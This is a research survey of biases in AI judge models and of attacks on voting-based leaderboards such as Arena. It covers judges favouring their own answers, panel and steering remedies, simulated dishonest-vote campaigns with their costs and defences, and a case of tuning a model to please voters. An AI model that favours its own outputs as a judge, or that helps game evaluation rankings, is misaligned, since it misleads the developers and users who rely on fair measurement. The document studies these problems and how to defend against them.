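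A panel helps less with ordinary mistakes than its size suggests. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, had nine judges from seven families decide how pairs of sentences were logically related, and compared their decisions with the majority of 100 human annotators. The judges often made the same mistakes. Kohli estimated the number of independent votes that the panel was worth as

Effective votes = k / (1 + (k − 1) × φ),

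where k is the number of judges and φ is the average correlation between their errors. With nine judges and a correlation of 0.391, this gives 9 / (1 + 8 × 0.391) ≈ 2.2 votes. However many similar judges an evaluator added, the number would stay below 1 / 0.391 ≈ 2.6. The panel was right 72.0% of the time and the best single judge 71.8%. On two other datasets the best judge beat the panel by 6.5 and 2.5 percentage points. A test with pairwise preferences gave a similar figure of 2.0 effective votes.

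Asking the same model several times helps even less. *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* (2026) reports that the small model Qwen3 1.7B was right 46.3% of the time with one vote, 47.5% with the majority of three and 48.2% with the majority of five.

A mixed panel can reduce self-preference even when it doesn't improve accuracy, because each judge favours a different model. In the medical comparisons in *The Judge Is Not Impartial*, GPT-5.6 Sol ranked its own answers 2.94 places (out of eight) higher than the other judges did. Averaging the rankings of all eight judges would reduce that advantage to 2.94 / 8 ≈ 0.37 places. Pombal and colleagues tested a majority vote of models from five companies, which also reduced self-preference but didn't remove it.

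Adding judges to a panel dilutes their individual preferences, but not a preference for a style that most of them like. A panel also favours the companies that have a judge on it. If Awuni and colleagues' four judges formed a panel with equal weights, Gemma's surplus from its own judge would shrink from 8.4 percentage points to 2.1, and Llama's from 3.4 to 0.9. A fifth model family with no judge on the panel would get no such surplus.

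### Excluding related judges

An evaluator can prevent these votes instead of diluting them. Mahbub and Feng suggest that no model should judge a comparison that includes its own answer. This could matter with recent models. In the medical study, the eight judges ranked their own answers an average of 1.22 places higher than the other judges did. Each place in a ranking of eight means beating one more of seven rivals, so this equals a head-to-head win rate about 17 percentage points higher. Some of that difference may reflect a judge's general preferences rather than anything specific to its own answers.

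Excluding a model from judging its own answers isn't enough, because judges also favour answers by related models, as Awuni and colleagues found. In the medical study, judges ranked their family's two answers 1.27 places higher than judges from other families did, though this average includes each judge's own answers. A safer rule excludes every judge from the same family as either model being compared.

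The drawback of this rule is that different comparisons have different judges. With judges from Gemma, Llama, Qwen and Yi, only the Qwen and Yi judges could compare Gemma with Llama, and only the Gemma and Llama judges could compare Qwen with Yi. Awuni and colleagues found that removing one family from a balanced panel changed between 2.2% and 13.4% of the outcomes. Some of those changes may be corrections, but others probably reflect the remaining judges' biases. Gemma judging alone disagreed with the balanced panel 58.3% of the time, mainly because it usually chose whichever answer came first.

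Company names also don't reveal every relationship between models. A judge may favour a model that another company trained on the judge's answers, and the family rule would let that judge vote.

### Instructions and reasoning

There is little sign that telling a judge to ignore authorship works. The judges in the medical study were told "do not infer or identify which model produced a candidate", but they still ranked their own answers 1.22 places higher than the other judges did. The scoring criteria weren't the cause, since the bias was 1.26 places when the judges ranked answers to a sample of 100 questions without any criteria.

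Having the judge reason before its verdict reduces the effect of formatting. In Soumik's study, it lowered the formatting bias from 0.76 to 0.60 for Gemini 2.5 Pro and from 0.68 to 0.49 for Claude Sonnet 4. Claude's agreement with human verdicts on ordinary chat requests rose from 58.0% to 65.2%, and reached 69.5% when Claude also scored each answer on five criteria and saw the pair in both orders. Gemini 2.5 Pro's agreement hardly changed.

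Reasoning has a less reliable effect on self-preference. Pombal and colleagues found that more reasoning effort didn't reduce self-preference when judges checked whether simple instructions were followed, and Roytburg and colleagues found that reasoning reduced it in some cases and increased it in others.

### Changing a judge's activations

Developers who can access a model's internal computations can also use steering, which adds a fixed pattern of numbers to the model's activations while it judges. *Breaking the Mirror* (Barzdukas, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) tested this on Llama 3.1 8B as it compared its own news summaries with GPT-3.5's. Three models from other families decided by majority which summary was better.

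The researchers built the patterns either by subtracting the average activations behind biased verdicts from those behind unbiased ones, or by adjusting a pattern step by step until it made the desired verdict more likely. They did this both with authorship hidden and with labels identifying Llama's own summary. For comparison, they trained Llama directly on preferred verdicts and tried a written warning about self-preference. The table shows the percentage of verdicts that each method reversed. A good method would reverse all the verdicts in the first column of figures and none in the others.

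| Method | Unjustified votes for itself | Justified votes for itself | Correct votes for GPT-3.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training on preferred verdicts | 49 | 11 | 8 |
| Averaged pattern, authors hidden | 97 | 87 | 23 |
| Adjusted pattern, authors hidden | 97 | 47 | 50 |
| Averaged pattern, authors labelled | 97 | 93 | 20 |
| Adjusted pattern, authors labelled | 23 | 78 | 83 |

The written warning reversed none of the unjustified votes. Three of the four patterns reversed 97% of them, but also reversed about half or more of the votes Llama had rightly given itself. The averaged patterns seem to have made Llama vote against its own summaries whether or not they were better.

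A made-up example shows the effect on accuracy. Suppose that in 100 comparisons, a judge casts 60 justified and 20 unjustified votes for itself, and 20 correct votes for its rival, so 80 verdicts are right. The adjusted pattern with authors hidden would correct about 19 of the unjustified votes but spoil 28 of the justified ones and 10 of the votes for the rival, leaving only about 61 verdicts right. Training would correct 10 and spoil about 8, leaving about 82 right. Training would therefore give the better judge, even though it reduces bias less.

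### Remedies and remaining leaks

The table compares the main remedies, including the name filters and synchronised displays described earlier. The evidence comes from judge models, except for the first two rows and the two statistical adjustments.

| Remedy | Cue it addresses | Evidence | Remaining leak |
|---|---|---|---|
| Discarding votes after identity questions | Names of models and companies | Arena's filter flagged less than 4% of votes; effect on ranks not measured separately | Style, and questions that avoid names |
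| Showing both answers at the same time | Difference in speed | No measurement of recognition | Style, and a long wait that suggests one model is slow |
| Replacing two words | Word choice | 3 to 7 points more correct votes in harmful cases for four judges (Mahbub and Feng) | Most of the wording, the layout and the content |
| Judge paraphrases its rival | Differences in style | Self-preference rose (Mahbub and Feng) | Content that the judge agrees with |
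| Restyling code | Coding habits | Accuracy rose in 8 of 12 combinations and fell in none (Mahbub and Feng) | Comments and the method of solution |
| Style control | Average effect of length and formatting | GPT-4o mini fell from 6th to 11th (LMSYS) | Reactions to a recognised maker, and constant habits |
| Adjusting for tone | Average effect of tone and emojis | Grok 3 fell and Claude 3.7 rose (Arena) | The same as for style control |
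| Mixed panel | One judge's preference for familiar text | Spread around human scores of 2.2 points, against 6.1 for GPT-3.5 (Verga and colleagues) | Shared tastes, and a smaller share of each judge's bias |
| Excluding related judges | Familiar text from the same family | Same-family surplus of 3.4 to 8.4 points to remove (Awuni and colleagues) | Judges related through training data |
| Telling judges not to identify authors | Deliberate guessing | Bias of 1.22 places despite the instruction (*The Judge Is Not Impartial*) | All cues in the text |
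| Reasoning before the verdict | Formatting | Bias fell from 0.76 to 0.60 and from 0.68 to 0.49 in two judges (Soumik) | Most of the formatting bias, and self-preference |
| Steering activations | The judge's internal preference for its own text | Up to 97% of unjustified votes reversed, along with 47% to 93% of justified ones (Barzdukas and colleagues) | Little bias towards itself, but many new errors |

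## From recognised models to shifted rankings

None of these remedies stops every voter from recognising a model. Researchers have therefore simulated how far the ranking could move in the extreme case, where a voter ignores the quality of the answers and votes only to raise or lower one model. They used copies of Arena's data, so the simulations did not affect the real ranking.

### Moving one model

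*Exploring and Mitigating Adversarial Manipulation of Voting-Based Leaderboards* simulates a voter who requests one comparison after another. If the voter thinks the target model wrote one of the answers, they vote for that answer to raise the model's ranking, or against it to lower the ranking. Otherwise they don't vote. Huang, Nasr and colleagues assumed that the voter is right 95% of the time, about as often as their word-count detectors were. They added the simulated votes to 1,670,250 real ones and recalculated the Bradley-Terry scores after every 1,000 comparisons. The table shows some of the results.

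| Model | Real votes | Change in rank | Dishonest votes | Comparisons requested |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 1.5 Pro (experimental) | 20,071 | 2nd to 1st | 696 | 45,000 |
| GPT-4o (May 2024) | 77,509 | 3rd to 2nd | 903 | 60,000 |
| GPT-4o (May 2024) | 77,509 | 3rd to 4th | 3,125 | 196,000 |
| GPT-4o mini | 19,307 | 4th to 5th | 163 | 10,000 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 47,703 | 5th to 4th | 322 | 18,000 |
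| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 47,703 | 5th to 1st | 3,127 | 206,000 |
| LLaMA 13B | 2,443 | 129th to 128th | 126 | 10,000 |
| LLaMA 13B | 2,443 | 129th to 125th | 381 | 24,000 |

Moving a model up or down one place in the rankings took fewer than 1,000 votes in most cases. The two exceptions among the top five models were lowering GPT-4o from third to fourth and raising GPT-4o mini from fourth to third, which each took 1,236 votes.

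The voter has to request far more comparisons than they vote on because Arena chooses the models. If it picks two of 129 models at random, the target appears in about one comparison in 65. In 206,000 comparisons, that makes

206,000 × 2/129 ≈ 3,194 appearances,

close to the 3,127 votes in the table.

The match also suggests that the published counts leave out votes cast by mistake. With a 5% false-alarm rate, the voter would mistake another model for the target in at least 10,000 of the other comparisons. A real attempt would therefore involve many more votes than the table shows, most of them for the wrong models, so it should be easier to notice.

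Low-ranked models moved more easily, mainly because they had fewer real votes. On average they needed only 30% as many dishonest votes as the top models to rise a few places. Suppose that a model has won half of n comparisons against equally strong opponents and then gets k extra wins. Its win rate becomes

(n/2 + k) / (n + k).

For a model with LLaMA 13B's 2,443 votes, 381 extra wins would raise the win rate to 56.7% and the score by 47 points. For a model with Claude 3.5 Sonnet's 47,703 votes, the same number of extra wins would raise the win rate to 50.4% and the score by less than 3 points. The gap to the next model also matters. GPT-4o mini had many votes but fell a place after only 163 more votes, presumably because its score was almost the same as Claude's.

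Arena has grown since then, but votes per model have grown less than total votes. Counting each vote once for both models involved, the average model had about 26,000 votes in the simulation and 43,000 on the text leaderboard of November 2026. New models' rankings are still easy to shift. Arena can list a model after as few as 1,000 votes, though it usually waits for more, and it may show new models more often than others.

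### Votes on other pairs

A vote can change a model's rank even if the model wasn't in the comparison. Suppose B is just ahead of A. A vote for C over B lowers B's score and may put A ahead of B. It also raises C's score, which makes A's earlier results against C look a little better.

Min and colleagues measured this effect on about 1.7 million Arena votes. When the dishonest voter knew the names of all the models and cast 20,000 votes, voting only in comparisons that included the target raised it by about four places on average. Voting in every comparison raised it by about ten. Even when the target never appeared in the comparisons, it rose five or six places, from about 92nd. Adding 100,000 votes by other users reduced the gains by only about one place.

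A more realistic test used 25 models, about 23,000 real votes and a classifier that had to recognise the models from their answers. Voting in every comparison raised the target model by three to five places on average. Voting only in comparisons that included the target raised it by less than two, even with perfect recognition. A version of the ranking that adjusts for answer length was no safer: targets rose about four places.

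These targets were mostly older, smaller models in the middle or lower part of the ranking, so the results provide little evidence about first place. But votes on other pairs can also affect a model's rank when nobody is trying to manipulate the ranking. If voters favour Claude over Gemini because they recognise Claude, Gemini loses points and GPT may overtake it.

### Defences and what they cost honest users

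Huang, Nasr and colleagues judged defences by how much they would raise the price of an attack:

Cost = ⌈N/m⌉ × c_account + N × c_action + c_detector.

N is the number of actions (comparisons or votes), m is the number that the site allows per account, and the brackets mean rounding up. The three costs are for an account, a single action, and building the detector that recognises the target. Without defences, one account is enough and actions cost almost nothing, so the attacker pays for little more than the detector, which cost at most $440 in the study.

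Requiring users to log in makes accounts harder to get, especially if the site asks for a phone number or an established social media profile. Most honest users already have these, so they don't need to get anything new. But some may ask different questions, or stop using the site, if they can no longer be anonymous. The votes would then come from a different set of people and prompts.

**Rate limits** lower m. With a limit of 50 comparisons per account, lifting Claude from fifth to first would take 4,120 accounts instead of one. The researchers suggest basing the limit on ordinary users' activity, such as the median. A limit at the median would restrict up to half of all users, including the most active ones.

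**Bot checks** raise an attacker's cost for each action. An attacker can pay a service to solve CAPTCHAs, the puzzles meant to keep out automated programs, but has to pay for every one. The puzzles also take up honest users' time, and requiring one before every vote would probably drive many of them away.

The site could also ignore repeated prompts, which would force the attacker to build a new detector for each prompt. At the study's estimate of $2.20 per prompt, 206,000 comparisons would cost about $453,000. The actual cost would probably be far lower, because Min and colleagues' classifier recognised models even on prompts it wasn't trained on. Ignoring repeated prompts would also discard votes from honest users, who often send the same short prompts, such as greetings.

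**Statistical tests** look for voters whose choices differ from everyone else's. The test in Huang, Nasr and colleagues' study multiplies the probabilities of a voter's choices, assuming that the voter is honest, to get a likelihood L. It then calculates

T = −2 ln L.

A large T means an unusual record. The site simulates many honest voters and flags the real voter if fewer than 1% of the simulated records are at least as unusual as theirs.

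This test caught attackers who voted at random whenever the target was absent, but not those whose other votes agreed with the public ranking. Min and colleagues likewise found that detection fell sharply when some of an attacker's votes were ordinary. The test also flags honest people, and at the 1% level it could exclude up to about 4,800 of the 477,322 users in the data. People with uncommon tastes would be most likely to lose their votes, which would make the ranking follow the majority more closely than it should.

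**Publishing slightly perturbed scores** is meant to catch attackers who base their votes on the published ranking. The site adds random noise to the scores it shows, so these attackers vote slightly differently from honest voters. More noise makes them easier to detect but gives every reader a less accurate ranking. With a true gap of 7 points between first and second place, as on Arena in November 2026, independent noise with a standard deviation of 5 points on each score would put the wrong model first about 16% of the time.

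Min and colleagues also tried discarding individual votes for a model that was unlikely to win. The strictest filter dropped such a vote if the rival had more than a 70% chance of winning, but the target still rose six or seven places. The filter could also considerably harm honest voting. If people prefer the stronger of two models 75% of the time, it would discard the other 25% of their votes, and the stronger model would appear to win every time.

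### Known incidents

Arena had bot protection, rate limits and a test for malicious users before it collaborated with Huang, Nasr and colleagues, and was adding login and further bot checks. Three members of the Arena team co-wrote the resulting paper, so they knew what to look for. In a note in the paper, Arena said it was "not aware of any attempts to adversarially manipulate the existing leaderboard", but the paper's results show that a careful attacker could have gone unnoticed.

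On September 17, 2025, Arena added a filter that removes the votes of people with statistically anomalous voting patterns. Arena said the filter was meant to exclude users whose votes are "arbitrary" rather than based on the quality of the answers. It didn't say how many votes the filter removed or whether any came from deliberate manipulation.

There seems to be no confirmed case of vote manipulation on Arena since then, though betting gives people a motive. Struct's *Will xAI have the best AI model on October 31* describes a betting market that paid out according to the top Arena score on October 31, 2025. The market had 1,636 traders and a volume of $240,000. In an online forum, one person claimed to have manipulated Arena votes and won money on bets of this kind. The Arena team disputed that its defences had failed, and the person's claim remains unconfirmed.

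The best-documented case of gaming Arena relied on tuning a model to appeal to voters rather than on casting false votes. Digital Watch's *LMArena tightens rules after Llama 4 incident* reports that Meta entered an experimental version of Llama 4 Maverick tuned this way, which reached second place, behind Gemini 2.5 Pro. Meta had labelled it experimental, but many people assumed it was the same as the public model, which turned out to lack the experimental version's expressive, emoji-filled answers.

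### Honest voters with a favourite

Unintended favouritism is harder to detect than an attack. An employee or enthusiast who recognises a model may favour it when two answers are close, and otherwise vote like everyone else.

Most people also vote too rarely for anyone to see a pattern. The users in Huang, Nasr and colleagues' data cast an average of 3.5 votes each. Suppose a more active user casts 100 votes and one company makes a tenth of the models. About 18 of the user's comparisons would pit one of that company's models against another company's. If the user chooses that company's model 70% of the time instead of 50%, it wins about 13 of the 18 instead of nine. About one impartial voter in 20 would choose it at least that often by chance, so a test at the 1% level would normally miss the bias.

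A record of 1,000 votes would make the same preference obvious but wouldn't reveal its cause. Someone who simply likes how Claude explains things would produce the same record as someone who recognises Claude and is loyal to Anthropic. Filtering out both voters would remove sincere judgements of the answers along with the bias.

The site could instead look at many voters together. If it knew which voters worked for each company, it could check whether those voters favour their employer's models more than other experienced users do. Login would help only if people used work accounts or declared their employer.

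The size of the effect depends on three quantities that nobody has measured on Arena. Let s be the share of a model's votes that come from staff and enthusiasts, q the share of those votes in which the voter recognises the model, and c, as before, how often those voters choose it. The share r in the earlier formula is then s × q, which gives

Gain in win rate = s × q × (c − ½).

The table shows three sets of assumed values.

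| Assumption | s | q | c | Gain in win rate (percentage points) | Gain in rating points |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 2% | 30% | 60% | 0.06 | 0.4 |
| Middle | 10% | 50% | 70% | 1.0 | 7 |
| High | 30% | 60% | 80% | 5.4 | 38 |

The low estimate is negligible. The middle estimate is enough to close the gap between first and second place in November 2026, and the high estimate exceeds the gap between first and fifteenth. The high value of q is close to Müller's adjusted score for telling three models apart, and recognition would probably be lower among dozens of models. The biggest unknown is s, because it depends on how often staff and enthusiasts vote.

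These gains would also be smaller if rivals had such supporters, because the biases would partly cancel out. Companies with many employees or devoted users would still come out ahead.

The effect of a burst of dishonest votes fades as more people vote, but a steady preference keeps shifting the score by the same amount while the margin of error shrinks. A model with 50,000 votes has a margin of roughly 3 points either way, so a bias of 7 points would look like a real lead.

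Arena may already have the data for a rough check of whether recognition shifts scores. When a model is first tested under a codename, Arena marks its score as preliminary until enough new votes arrive after its public release. Voters can't easily learn whose model it is before the release. If the scores of well-liked companies' models tended to rise afterwards, recognition would be one possible explanation. The check would be rough because a release also attracts new users with different questions, and some voters may have recognised the company's style from the start. Arena doesn't seem to have published such a comparison.

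### From votes to training

Blind comparisons may affect how models are developed as well as how they rank. Arena says in its policy, updated on April 30, 2026, that when it tests unreleased models, it removes personal and sensitive information from conversation data and shares the data with the models' developers "to help them improve their models". It doesn't specify whether the data include votes or whether developers train on the data. Arena also releases some of its data to the public.

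Since September 2025, Arena has also sold AI developers and other companies detailed analyses of model performance based on users' feedback, according to IT之家's Chinese news report *短短10个月几乎翻倍，AI模型评测平台Arena估值升至31亿美元* (2026). Its annualised revenue reached $100 million in June 2026. These analyses give developers another way to learn what Arena's voters like.

Large developers probably learn the most. Arena denies favouring them in testing before release, and says that any developer can submit as many versions as its capacity allows. It adds that larger companies submit more because they build more models. If each test comes with conversation data, these companies will also receive more of it, even if the rules are the same for everyone.

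A developer who has the votes can use them to train a reward model. For each comparison, the training reduces

Loss = −log σ(R(chosen) − R(rejected)),

where R is the reward model's score for an answer. If voters favour a company they recognise, the reward model can learn to give higher scores to that company's style, even though it never sees the names. It would then reward any chatbot that writes in the same way, whoever makes it.

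Training can make a small bias much larger. Suppose that, between equally good answers, favouritism makes one style win 51% of the time. The reward model learns a gap of ln(0.51/0.49) ≈ 0.04 between the styles. A common way of training a chatbot maximises the reward minus a penalty for drifting away from the original model. If β is the strength of the penalty, then ideally

New odds of using the style = old odds × exp(gap / β).

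With β = 0.1, an advantage of one percentage point in the votes would lead a chatbot that used the style in 50% of its answers to use it in about 60%. A stronger penalty would reduce this change, and a real reward model might not learn such a weak signal.

There is little direct evidence about this last step. *RSI Arena* shows that using votes as feedback can change how a chatbot writes, but not how much of the change, if any, came from voters who recognised a model. To test this, a site could ask voters to guess which model wrote each answer. A researcher could then train one reward model on all the votes and another on an equally large set that excludes votes from people who guessed correctly, and compare how the two score the same content written in different companies' styles. Nobody seems to have published such a test.
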